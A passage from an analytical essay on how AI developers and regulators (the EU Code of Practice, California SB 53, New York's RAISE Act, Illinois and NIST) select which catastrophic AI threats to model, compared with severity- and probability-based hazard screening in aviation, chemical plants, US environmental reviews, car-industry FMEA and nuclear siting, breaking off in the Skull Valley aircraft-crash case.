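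Six further characteristics count in favour of calling a risk systemic, but none is required. The harm may grow with the model's capabilities or with its number of users. It may also happen too fast for anyone to respond, set off other harms, be hard to reverse, or take only a few people to cause. OpenAI and Meta exclude harms that build up slowly and that society could repair, but such harms can still qualify as systemic under the Code.

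None of these nine characteristics is a probability. Likelihood comes up indirectly when the company looks at the sources of a risk. Most of the sources in the Code are things a model can do or tends to do, such as evading oversight, but one is the "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors". In the blackout example, the number of capable and motivated attackers largely determines the chance that somebody tries to attack the grid. The company has to consider that chance but doesn't yet have to put a number on it.

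### Where probability comes in

The first duty to estimate the probability of harm is in Measure 3.4:

"Signatories will estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk."

By then the company has already chosen its risks and written scenarios for them. (Measure 1.1 does require companies to forecast when their models will reach the next level of danger, and such a forecast may take the form of a probability distribution. But it concerns the arrival of a capability, not of a harm.)

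The estimate can be very rough. One example format in the Code is a grid in which a risk is "unlikely" and its impact "high". The two analysts who disagreed about the blackout could both choose that box, although one thinks the deaths are 150 times as likely as the other does. The estimate also does not have to decide anything by itself. Companies must define their levels of acceptable risk in terms of what a model can do, and they may add estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues give much the same advice.

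Probability does appear earlier in the Code, in the introductory recitals. Recital 9 concerns the appendix with the types of risk, the characteristics and the list of four. In cases of doubt, companies should interpret that appendix in light of "the probability and severity of harm". The phrase goes back to the AI Act, which defines "risk" in Article 3(2) as a combination of the two.

A company could try to use this recital to leave a far-fetched threat off its list. The recital applies only in cases of doubt, so the company couldn't use it to exclude any of the four specified risks, but it might justify excluding a borderline one. Recital 7, by contrast, applies the precautionary principle to risks that nobody can yet assess completely, and calls for companies to consider where the technology is heading when they identify risks. So a lack of data is not in itself a reason to drop a threat.

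The three essential characteristics come from the Act's definition of "systemic risk" in Article 3(65). A systemic risk is a kind of risk, which by definition combines probability and severity. A threat with zero probability would therefore fail the Act's definition, but the definition sets no minimum above zero, and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe is still a risk. The word "significant" in the definition describes the impact, not the probability.

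### What the list of four amounts to

The Code itself sets the four specified risks, and they don't appear to have been chosen simply for being the worst. The Code mentions concentration of power as an example of a risk that companies should consider, but it isn't one of the four, although a permanent seizure of power could be at least as bad as a campaign of manipulation. Harmful manipulation is on the list, even though OpenAI had decided that persuasion doesn't meet its own definition of severe harm.

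The drafters may instead have judged these four risks likely enough to deserve everyone's attention. They considered the sources of each risk, including the attackers' numbers and motives. The entries for weapons and cyber offence also refer to likelihood indirectly. They cover AI that makes attacks much easier to attempt, which would make them more common, and AI that increases the damage an attack could do. But the drafters give no probabilities. They also say they took "international approaches" into account, so the list is probably based partly on risks that other governments and experts had already agreed to worry about.

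A company cannot apply a probability cut-off to the four categories. If it puts the chance that its model contributes to a nuclear attack at one in a billion per year, it still has to write a scenario, model the risk and estimate it. It can then use the low probability to help show that the risk is acceptable, and the Code's principle of proportionality also lets it document a small risk in less detail. This resembles choosing threats by severity after a plausibility test, except that the drafters have already decided that the four risks pass.

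A fixed list protects against missed threats in the areas it names, but some of the threat models it requires will be wasted. A team that can build five threat models a year would need four of them to cover each specified risk just once, leaving one for a threat it found itself. This is probably a small burden for the few very large companies the drafters had in mind, because their AI models are general enough to be relevant to all four areas. The burden would be much heavier for a smaller company, and the chairs warned that hundreds of AI models may soon exceed the Act's computing threshold.

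### "Foreseeable and material" in California

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

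AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, has the full definition of a catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

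This bar for severity is far below the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. But the three kinds of incident exclude a lot. If the criminals behind the blackout directed the AI system throughout, the attack had human oversight and the system didn't escape its user's control, so the blackout apparently wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk in California, however likely it was. If the criminals only named the target and let the system do the rest, the blackout might well count. Both versions are cyber offence under the EU Code.

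Whether the law also screens by likelihood depends on two words that its list of definitions doesn't explain.

"Foreseeable" is most naturally read as a plausibility test. Anyone who can describe how a harm would come about can foresee it, and both analysts can do that for the blackout. People also use the word more strictly, as when they say nobody could have foreseen a freak accident, even if somebody could have imagined it. But treating "foreseeable" as a cut-off would require a probability below which a harm stops being foreseeable, and the law doesn't give one.

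"Material" looks more like a condition on probability. The law already specifies how severe the harm must be, and it covers the model's causal role by requiring that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. Calling the risk itself "material" therefore adds little unless it excludes risks too improbable to matter. On this reading, which a court could reject, the law combines a plausibility test with a loose, unquantified probability cut-off. The optimistic analyst, who puts the probability of the blackout deaths at one in 10,000 per year, might call the risk immaterial, while the pessimist, who puts it at 1.5%, surely wouldn't.

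The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts California's definition with New York's bill at the time, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. In its ordinary sense, "probable" is much harder to satisfy than California's wording and would exclude nearly every catastrophe that AI companies prepare for, including the pessimist's blackout.

SB 53 also sets a lower standard for identifying dangerous capabilities. It requires a developer to describe its thresholds for identifying capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". So even if "material" implies some minimum probability, a capability needs only to possibly pose a risk above that minimum to count at this stage.

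SB 53 regulates what companies disclose more than how they choose which threats to model. A developer must publish its framework and, with each new model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to explain why it left a threat out. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company that dismisses a threat as negligible might therefore have to show that it had some basis for doing so, which makes it legally safer not to mention the threat at all.

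This light approach is defensible. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A list of threats in a statute might be out of date within a year or two. But transparency can improve triage only if companies have to disclose how they did it, and the law does little to require this.

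### New York, Illinois and the federal guidance

New York has since adopted California's definition almost word for word. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) uses the same "foreseeable and material risk" wording, thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and three kinds of incident. The definition no longer includes the phrase "probable consequence", and it also drops "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which developers had to test for under the older text that Counsel Stack reproduces.

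The duties in California and New York are nearly the same too, but the wording differs. A developer in California must describe how it "approaches" its thresholds and assessments, while the New York State Senate's *Section 1421* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A regulator could perhaps use New York's wording to press a company on why its thresholds cover some threats and not others. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that large developers must register with the state by 1 January and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

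In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to those in the other two states' laws. Unlike those laws, it requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Auditors will check whether a company complies with the law and with its own framework. This should reveal whether the company skipped an assessment it promised, but may not reveal whether it chose poorly which threats to assess.

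The federal government has only voluntary guidance. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, is a second draft that apparently never became final. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) that the draft was still active as of August 2025. The draft covers deliberate misuse but not accidents, so it leaves out much of what companies mean by loss of control.

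NIST's draft sets out seven objectives, which organisations should consider together. The first is to identify potential misuse, and the fourth is to measure the risk, after making plans and protecting the model from theft. The draft also explains why an early measurement would be hard to trust. An attack usually takes a chain of tasks, and AI helps with only some of them. Controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the model does, and criminals may already have tools that suit them better. Developers also find it difficult to imitate a real attacker, and an inexpensive early test may suggest a danger that disappears under more realistic conditions.

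These problems affect estimates of severity as well as likelihood, since a developer that can't simulate an attack will also struggle to say how many people it would kill. But they affect likelihood more, because it depends on every step leading to the harm. The draft doesn't put severity first, since it places sexual abuse images, which people already produce with AI, alongside biological weapons, which nobody has yet built with its help.

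### How OpenAI put the rules into practice

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's law and the EU Code with a single document. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for the risks that either of them covers, and borrows from both in its definition. The words "foreseeable and material" come from California, and so do the figures, with a small change. The company refers to more than 50 "fatalities", where the law also counts serious injuries. (OpenAI gives this only as an example of what the definition includes, so it may not intend a narrower rule.)

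OpenAI's four categories are the same as the EU's. The descriptions of cyber offence and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks follow the Code almost word for word, and the description of loss of control adds California's list of crimes. OpenAI says it chose the categories through a holistic assessment that also drew on legal requirements, but the close match suggests that those requirements largely determined the choice.

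As a result, OpenAI now has two lists of threats with different severity thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers harms to thousands of people and doesn't track nuclear weapons or manipulation. The new document sets the threshold at about 50 deaths and includes both threats. OpenAI acknowledges the difference and says its own framework may define catastrophic risk in another way and go beyond what the law requires.

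The nuclear case shows how much choice a company keeps even when the list of risks is mandatory. OpenAI has three tiers of capability for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The second tier covers known biological or chemical threats. The top tier covers new threats comparable to the most dangerous biological agents, or a model that can produce a biological threat without human help. Neither describes a nuclear capability. OpenAI repeats its earlier reasons for this, including the scarcity of fissile material, and promises to keep working on threat models. So it covers the category that the Code requires but chooses which threats within it to prioritize, partly by likelihood.

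OpenAI says that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for three of the four categories. Where practicable, it does this with its tiers, which describe what a model could do or help someone do. A reader can learn from a tier that a model would help a beginner make a known biological weapon, but not how many beginners would try or how often they would succeed. The tiers are therefore much closer to a measure of capability than to a probability, though they may well be enough to comply, since the Code permits qualitative estimates.

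OpenAI is still developing a way to assess manipulation, and the section on it describes no levels of capability, unlike those for the other three categories. The Code doesn't seem to allow for this, because it requires a company to estimate the probability and severity of every risk it identifies and to set measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses influence operations better than testing beforehand. Monitoring may reduce the harm more, but the company would still need some estimate of the risk to know whether its monitoring was good enough.

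## Fields that classify hazards by severity first

Aircraft engineers classify each failure by how bad it would be before they ask how likely it is. US chemical plants have to analyse a worst-case release without considering its likelihood. Both practices have lasted for decades, largely because an aircraft has a limited number of functions and a tank holds a known amount of chemical. US environmental reviews had no such limits, and the government repealed the rule that required them to include a worst-case analysis within eight years. In this respect, modelling AI threats is more like reviewing environmental effects than like analysing aircraft or tanks.

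### One cockpit failure, step by step

Manufacturers of large airliners have to show regulators that the aircraft's systems are safe enough. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes an accepted way to do this. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or went wrong. They do this early in the design, before any detailed analysis, to decide which failures need more study and how much.

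Engineers put each failure in one of five classes according to its effect. The class then determines the highest probability the FAA will accept for that failure.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About one in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About one in 100,000 |
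| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About one in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About one in a billion |

In an example of a catastrophic failure from the International Federation of Airworthiness, pilots lose all the information on their cockpit displays while flying on instruments.

1. They name the function, which is to show the pilots their speed, height and angle to the horizon.
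2. They describe the failure. Every display goes blank while the aircraft is in cloud.
3. They judge the effect. The pilots can't tell whether the aircraft is level and may lose control of it, so the failure is catastrophic. Nobody has yet asked how often displays fail.
4. They look up the requirement. The probability must be around one in a billion per flight hour or lower, and no single fault may be able to cause the failure.
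5. They analyse the design to find out whether it meets the requirement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aircraft has two separate display systems and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both is

0.00001 × 0.00001 = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion, which is well within the limit. Then an engineer notices that both systems draw power from the same unit, which fails about once in ten million hours. The chance of losing every display is now about one in ten million, a hundred times the limit. A more reliable power unit wouldn't save the design, because a single fault could still cause a catastrophe. The manufacturer has to add a second source of power. It can't argue that aircraft spend little of their time in cloud, either. For conditions that an aircraft should be able to handle, such as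 flying on instruments, the FAA usually tells engineers to assume a probability of 1.

The class also determines how much work the engineers do. For a minor failure, they may only need to check the design and how the equipment fits into the aircraft. For a hazardous or catastrophic failure, they normally do a detailed safety analysis, although they can use a simpler one for very conventional systems.

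Engineers may disregard a fault if every experienced person would conclude that it "simply would not occur". The FAA forbids them to use probabilities to make this judgement. The rule works like a plausibility test, but it excludes very few faults, because a fault stays on the list if even one well-informed person thinks it might occur.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in aircraft systems. They wanted Concorde to do better than that, so all its catastrophic system failures together had to stay below one in ten million. Adding up every such failure proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 of them and gave each an equal share:

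0.0000001 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001

Once an aircraft is in service, regulators use likelihood much earlier. *The common European risk classification scheme*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), sets out how authorities score the incidents that airlines report. One score measures how bad the accident could have been, and another measures how many safety barriers remained to prevent it. Each step down in the barrier score multiplies the risk value by ten. A near miss with a barrier score of 3 that could have killed more than 100 people gets a risk value of 1,000. One with a barrier score of 1 that could have killed between 2 and 19 people gets 10,000 and goes into the highest risk group.

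This amounts to ranking by expected harm. It is practical because an incident provides evidence of how close it came to an accident. Engineers with a new design on paper have no such evidence, so they start from severity.

### Why chemical plants analyse two accidents

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous substances. Every such site must analyse a worst-case release and compile a five-year history of its accidents, according to *Applicability*, CustomsMobile's reprint of the current regulation. EPA's *How many worst case release scenarios must be analyzed and documented* explains that the worst case is the release with the greatest distance to an "endpoint". The endpoint is roughly where a toxic cloud, fire or blast has weakened to a set level.

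For toxic substances, the owner has to use fixed assumptions and doesn't have to say what caused the release. EPA's *Must I anticipate a specific cause for the worst-case scenario* adds that a cause, such as a fire or explosion, would make no difference to the analysis. This requires even less than a plausibility test, which requires a causal path. It comes close to screening by severity alone, but it doesn't produce unrealistic scenarios, because the plant limits what can happen. A tank can't release more chlorine than it holds, and we know it could leak without having to explain how.

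The worst case helps determine how strictly the EPA regulates a plant. Its rule (EPA, 1996) sorts processes into three groups based on what a worst-case release could do outside the site, on past accidents and on whether a workplace safety standard applies. Operators have minimal duties for processes that couldn't affect the public. This reasoning is sound and needs no estimate of probability, because if the largest possible release can't reach the neighbours, a smaller one can't either.

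A plant may be extremely safe even if its worst release could reach a large town, and smaller leaks may put its neighbours in more danger than the worst case does. Plants with more than minimal duties therefore also have to analyse at least one alternative release for each toxic substance, and one for all their flammable substances together. According to J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program* (2022), another reprint of the rules, the alternative has to be more likely than the worst case. It must also reach an endpoint outside the site, unless no such scenario exists. A typical example would be a leak from a hose used to unload a tanker.

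The two scenarios are useful for different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a burst tank would send a toxic cloud 15 kilometres and endanger 100,000 people, while a leaking hose would endanger 300 people within 600 metres. A fire service that planned only for the burst tank might have a plan to evacuate the town but no quick way to tell the residents of a few streets to shut their windows. If it planned only for the hose, a burst tank would overwhelm it. The worst case is also little help with prevention, because it specifies no cause and so the plant's engineers can't use it to decide which valve or hose to replace.

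That last weakness would matter a lot to an AI developer, who can't tell which abilities to test for if a disaster scenario has no stated cause. But a team could still use the pairing by writing two scenarios for each area of risk, an extreme one and a likelier one that is still above its severity threshold. It would only have to compare the two probabilities, which is much easier than estimating either. The two analysts who disagreed by a factor of 150 about the blackout would surely agree that a two-day power cut is more likely than a two-week one.

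### The worst-case rule in US environmental reviews

Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to write an environmental impact statement before approving a major project that could significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued a rule for cases in which important information was missing (reproduced in the Federal Register, 1986). If an agency couldn't get the information, or could get it only at exorbitant cost, it had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to add a "worst case analysis" and give some idea of how likely that case was. For a new oil port, the worst case might be a tanker losing its entire cargo.

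So the rule required agencies to give the probability of the worst case along with the worst case itself, but only when missing information made both hard to estimate. It also applied to any significant harm, so an agency could have to write a worst-case analysis for something far short of a catastrophe.

In 1983 the council proposed requiring agencies to do a worst-case analysis only for harms above a threshold of probability. Yost (1983), in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, defended the existing rule, saying that it applied only in "rare but important circumstances" and that its basic requirements were simple. Other critics said a threshold would weaken the study of unlikely but severe harms, which was the rule's main purpose. The council withdrew the proposal in 1984.

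Two years later it repealed the worst-case requirement, partly because the analysis had no natural end. An analyst can always make a worst case worse by adding another variable. They can start with the tanker losing its cargo, then add a storm, then set the storm in the spawning season. If each addition doubles the damage but makes the scenario one-tenth as likely, the expected harm falls by four-fifths each time, even as the worst case grows.

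The council also heard from Paul Slovic, a researcher on how people perceive risk, that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) was worried about the courts too, because some judges had used the rule to make agencies go beyond the "rule of reason", the principle that an agency doesn't have to discuss remote and highly speculative consequences. The council thought agencies were spending time and money on analyses that decision-makers didn't find useful.

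Some commenters on the repeal didn't accept this account. They suspected that agencies disliked worst-case analysis because it forced them to admit what their projects might do. The council replied that such an analysis was possible but flawed, and that the new rule wouldn't let agencies avoid discussing severe harms. Business and industry submitted 81 of the 184 comments, more than any other group.

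Under the new rule, an agency that couldn't get important information had to:

- state that the information was missing;
- explain why it mattered;
- summarise the credible scientific evidence;
- evaluate the possible harm using methods that scientists generally accept.

The agency still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, as long as the analysis rested on credible evidence and not "pure conjecture". According to the Federal Register, some people wanted agencies to state how probable each harm was. The council declined to require this but encouraged agencies to include such figures when they were fairly reliable.

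The repeal is therefore weak evidence for putting probability first, because the new rule dropped the old rule's demand for an indication of probability. The council added a stricter plausibility test, which required an agency to have scientific evidence for a harm and not merely a story about it. Of the four screening rules, the new version was closest to the one that screens by severity after a plausibility test.

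The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1989 in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*. The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State, and opponents said it hadn't properly studied the effects on a herd of mule deer. A lower court ruled that if the agency couldn't get enough information about the deer, it had to analyse the worst case, even though the Council on Environmental Quality had repealed that rule. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the law had never required worst-case analysis and that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reasons for repealing the rule. It also noted that agencies still had to describe the consequences of a remote but potentially severe impact.

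Neither version of the rule is in force today. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed in January that the council had removed all its rules on environmental reviews. The council did this for a reason unrelated to worst cases. President Trump had revoked the 1977 order that told it to issue binding rules, and it concluded that it had no power to issue them without that order.

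Agencies now follow their own procedures; the Department of the Interior (2026), for example, keeps most of its procedures in a handbook. Agencies may still rely on the council's former rules in reviews under way. Since Congress amended it in 2023, the law has required agencies to cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects. The 1986 rule had made clear that this term included unlikely catastrophes. Scarlett (2025), in *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, points out that agencies need new research only if it is essential to the choice and doesn't take unreasonable time or money.

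A recent case about nuclear power shows how an agency can study severe accidents in detail despite their low probability, and use that probability later to judge how much they matter. In July, the D.C. Circuit's *Beyond Nuclear v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) upheld the commission's finding that severe reactor accidents would have a "small" environmental impact. The commission reached this finding by weighting the accidents' serious consequences by their very low probability, but only after studying them in an appendix of more than 100 pages. It also calculated that the risk would have to be over a hundred times higher to put the finding in doubt.

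### How multiplying scores can hide a severe failure

Engineers in many industries use failure mode and effects analysis. They go through the parts or functions of a product, ask how each could fail and trace the effects. In car manufacturing, for example, teams have traditionally rated each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales:

- **Severity:** how bad the effect is.
- **Occurrence:** how often the cause arises.
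- **Detection:** how hard it is to catch the problem before it reaches the customer.

They then multiply the three scores and deal with the highest products first.

This can put a deadly failure near the bottom of the list. Suppose a team scores a rare loss of braking and a common fault in the windscreen wipers:

brakes: 10 × 2 × 3 = 60

wipers: 5 × 6 × 5 = 150

The team would fix the wipers first. If it acted only on products above 100, it would do nothing about the brakes.

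The problem is that a severity score of 10 counts only twice as much as a score of 5, although a fatal crash is far more than twice as bad as a smeared windscreen. If each year the brakes fail in one car in a million, with a loss of $10 million each time, and the wipers fail in one car in 1,000, with a loss of $200, then the expected annual loss per car is $10 for the brakes and 20 cents for the wipers. The expected loss from the brakes is 50 times as large, yet the wipers score higher by a factor of 2.5.

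So the example counts against multiplying scores, but not against ranking by expected harm. It is still a warning for AI developers, because a team that can't estimate real probabilities will be tempted to use scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, an AI-assisted pandemic that kills ten million people might get a 5 and the blackout that kills 2,000 a 4. Multiplying both by the same probability score would make the pandemic seem only slightly worse.

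Car makers' guidance has since moved away from multiplying the scores for severity, occurrence and detection. The *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, which the American and German industry associations published in 2019, instead uses tables that give each failure a high, medium or low priority. The tables give most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection, so a failure that could kill someone can get a high priority even if the product of its three scores is modest. But a deadly failure can still get a low priority if the team is confident that it will almost never happen.

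### Whether AI threats meet the same conditions

Engineers can list the functions of an aircraft because they designed each one for a purpose. People use general-purpose AI systems for some purposes that the developers never thought of, so nobody can list everything that might go wrong. That matters because the limit of one in a billion keeps an aircraft safe only if there are about 100 possible catastrophic failures. If there were 10,000 and each only just met the limit, their combined probability would be one in 100,000 per flight hour, which is ten times the rate of severe accidents that the British regulators started from.

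Aviation has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The FAA accepts that engineers can't examine every possible fault in every part of modern electronics, so it lets them analyze what the equipment does instead. To make up for the lost detail, they assume that every fault leads to the outcome they fear. Meta similarly assumes that a loss of control would eventually end in catastrophe. This approach shortens the list of threats, but it also makes each one look worse than it probably is.

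AI threats have no obvious upper limit on severity either. The number of seats limits how many people on board a crash can kill, but the harm from an engineered disease depends on how easily it spreads, how quickly governments respond and what people do in the meantime. An analyst who wants a worse scenario can always change one of these factors, as analysts could when working out the worst case for a tanker. If a company chose threats purely by their worst outcome, severity would no longer help it choose, because almost any threat could lead to human extinction after enough extra steps.

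Developers could limit this by fixing some assumptions in advance, as the EPA does. They might specify the attacker's skills and budget, the kind of pathogen and the time before governments respond, and compare threats on that basis. OpenAI's capability tiers already do a little of this when they distinguish known biological threats from new ones. The 1986 environmental rule's requirement for credible evidence would also help, but it might exclude a threat because the AI systems that could cause it are too new for anyone to have studied.

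Aviation can classify hazards by severity first because the manufacturer must deal with probability before the aircraft carries passengers. The regulator sets a maximum probability for each class of failure and can refuse to approve the design. The EU Code sets no maximum and lets companies decide what risk is acceptable, and the US state laws don't require company frameworks to estimate probability.

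A fixed limit would be hard to apply to AI anyway, because many of the probabilities depend on what people choose to do. Even the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put numbers on mistakes by flight crews. It also exempts evacuation slides and emergency lighting from its probability limits, because too many different things can lead to an evacuation to calculate the odds. For that equipment, it instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability.

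This seems a better model for AI misuse than the cockpit displays. Unlike a faulty power unit, criminals decide whether to attack, and they change their methods when a developer adds a safeguard. For such threats, a regulator could require specific safeguards once an AI model has a certain capability, without first estimating how likely an attack is. That would fit Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on capabilities.

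Aircraft manufacturers also analyse every hazardous and catastrophic failure, so a mistaken guess about likelihood can't remove a severe one from the list. An AI team that can't model every severe threat has to leave some out. If all of them could kill millions of people, severity does little to help the team decide which.

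## Fields that drop hazards below a probability cut-off

A team that can't study every severe hazard can leave out the very unlikely ones. Nuclear regulators have done this with explicit numbers for about half a century, and European governments do something similar when they decide which disasters to plan for. A cut-off saves a lot of work, and outsiders can check how a regulator applied it. But it is only as reliable as the probability estimates behind it, and it works best for accidents with long records, such as aircraft crashes.

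The two most famous failures in these fields, the Fukushima meltdowns and Britain's poor preparation for Covid-19, were not caused by a badly chosen cut-off. Fukushima's owner had a worrying tsunami estimate but didn't act on it in time. British planners had put new diseases on their list of risks but expected any outbreak to be far milder than Covid-19.

### When "credible" had no number

Reactor engineers used to plan for the "maximum credible accident". According to Mounfield, who wrote about the siting of nuclear plants, the industry commonly used this phrase for extreme accidents until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Engineers often called an accident "incredible" when they could describe how it would happen but considered it too unlikely to design for. The word "credible" therefore worked as a probability cut-off without a number.

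*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how hard it was to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. In 1957, a US government study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the country's nuclear programme, polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor each year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. The commission had the study updated in the 1960s but didn't publish the update. In it, one contractor could say only that the chance of a major accident was at most one in 500 years of operation, while a second method gave a chance between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion.

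Nuclear regulators at first managed without a numerical probability cut-off, because they believed that the containment building around a reactor would hold in any accident. In 1966, experts realised that the molten core of a large new reactor might break through it. Regulators could no longer argue that a disaster was impossible, so they had to argue that it was very improbable.

They soon had to decide how low a probability was low enough. The manufacturer General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when it should at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. During this dispute, the commission's staff set an informal goal of one in a million for a major accident of any kind and one in ten million for any single scenario. Wellock points out that nobody could verify such goals, since that would take generations of operating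 experience.

In 1975, a team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, published the first full estimate of the risk from a nuclear reactor. They traced chains of failures through its pumps, valves and power supplies, gave each failure a probability and combined the results. Critics attacked the data and the calculations, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) partly rejected the study. Its reputation recovered because it had identified weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island. So the study was useful for finding accidents that engineers had neglected, whether or not its final probabilities were right.

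### Screening a nuclear plant's neighbours

Regulators now use cut-offs mainly to decide which outside hazards a plant must withstand. A chemical works nearby might explode, for example, or an aircraft might crash into the reactor building. The UN's nuclear agency, IAEA (2023), explains that each such scenario would in principle need its own analysis, but that only a few are likely to matter. It recommends roughly these steps:

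1. Map everything in the region that could cause an accident, including things that may be built later.
2. Drop any source that is too far away to harm the plant.
3. Estimate the yearly probability of each remaining type of event, and drop those below the cut-off.
4. Analyse the rest in detail.

The second step doesn't use probability and follows the same reasoning as the US rule for chemical plants whose largest possible release can't reach the neighbours. For the third step, some countries use a cut-off of one in ten million per reactor per year.

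The IAEA wants engineers to compare the cut-off with the total probability of a whole type of event, such as all aircraft crashes. Otherwise a team could get almost any hazard below the cut-off by dividing it into more detailed scenarios. Suppose an AI company uses a cut-off of one in 1,000 per year and thinks the yearly chance of a deadly attack on a power grid is one in 500. If it splits the attack into ten equally likely versions, each has a chance of one in 5,000, and the company drops all ten.

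Hazards that are truly separate can also add up. The NRC's *Evaluation of Potential Accidents* (1981) gives the example of a plant near a factory, a railway, a road and a shipping lane, each with a chance of about one in ten million per year of causing a damaging blast. Each may be acceptable alone, but together they come to four in ten million, and the plant may need more protection. The total depends on how many hazards there are, as it does with catastrophic failures in an aircraft. If an AI team drops 200 unrelated threats, each with a chance of one in 2,000 per year, there is a nearly 10% chance that at least one happens within a year.

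The American cut-off is also less strict than it looks. The NRC aims for one in ten million per year but acknowledges that data on such rare events are often missing. It therefore accepts an estimate of about one in a million if there are reasonable arguments that the true figure is lower.

In return for these complications, reviewers can dismiss many hazards very quickly. Under the NRC's *Aircraft Hazards* (2010), they can check an airport more than ten miles away by squaring the distance in miles and multiplying by 1,000. If the airport handles fewer takeoffs and landings per year than that, they need no further calculation. At a proposed store for used nuclear fuel about 50 miles from Salt Lake City, the limit would be roughly

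50² × 1,000 = 2,500,000

The NRC expected the city's airport to handle 552,000 takeoffs and landings in 2021, so its reviewers could set the whole airport aside.

### Fighter jets over Skull Valley

A proposed store for spent nuclear fuel in Skull Valley, Utah, was to hold up to 4,000 steel and concrete casks. F-16 fighters flew through the valley thousands of times a year on their way to a training range. The company had to show either that the probability of a crash into the casks was less than one in a million per year, or that a crash would do no serious harm. The state of Utah opposed the project. A panel of three judges heard the evidence and gave its ruling in the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Partial Initial Decision (Regarding “Credible Accidents”)* (2003).

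All sides accepted the NRC's basic formula:

hits per year = crashes per mile flown × flights per year × target area ÷ width of the flight path

By the board's figures, an F-16 crashes 2.736 times in every 100 million miles, and 7,040 flights a year pass the site. That makes about 0.000193 crashes a year for each mile of the route. The pilots use a path about six miles wide, so there are about 0.000032 crashes a year for each square mile below. The casks present a target of 0.1337 square miles, which includes an allowance for the angle at which an aircraft comes down.

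0.000032 × 0.1337 = 0.0000043

That is 4.3 in a million per year, more than four times the cut-off. The parties had put different numbers into the same formula:

| | Company | NRC staff | Utah | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per 100 million miles | 2.736 | 2.736 | 4.10 | 2.736 |
| Flights per year | 5,870 | 3,520 | 7,040 | 7,040 |
| Width of flight path (miles) | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Hits per million years | 2.15 | 1.29 | 7.72 | 4.29 |

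Even the company's own numbers were above the cut-off, so it proposed another factor. Its experts, former senior air force officers, argued that a pilot would still be in control in 90% of crashes and would steer away from the casks in 95% of those. Only 14.5% of the crashing aircraft would then hit the site. This factor would have reduced the board's result from 4.29 in a million to 0.62 in a million, and the store would have passed. The case therefore depended on how well the experts could predict what pilots do in an emergency.

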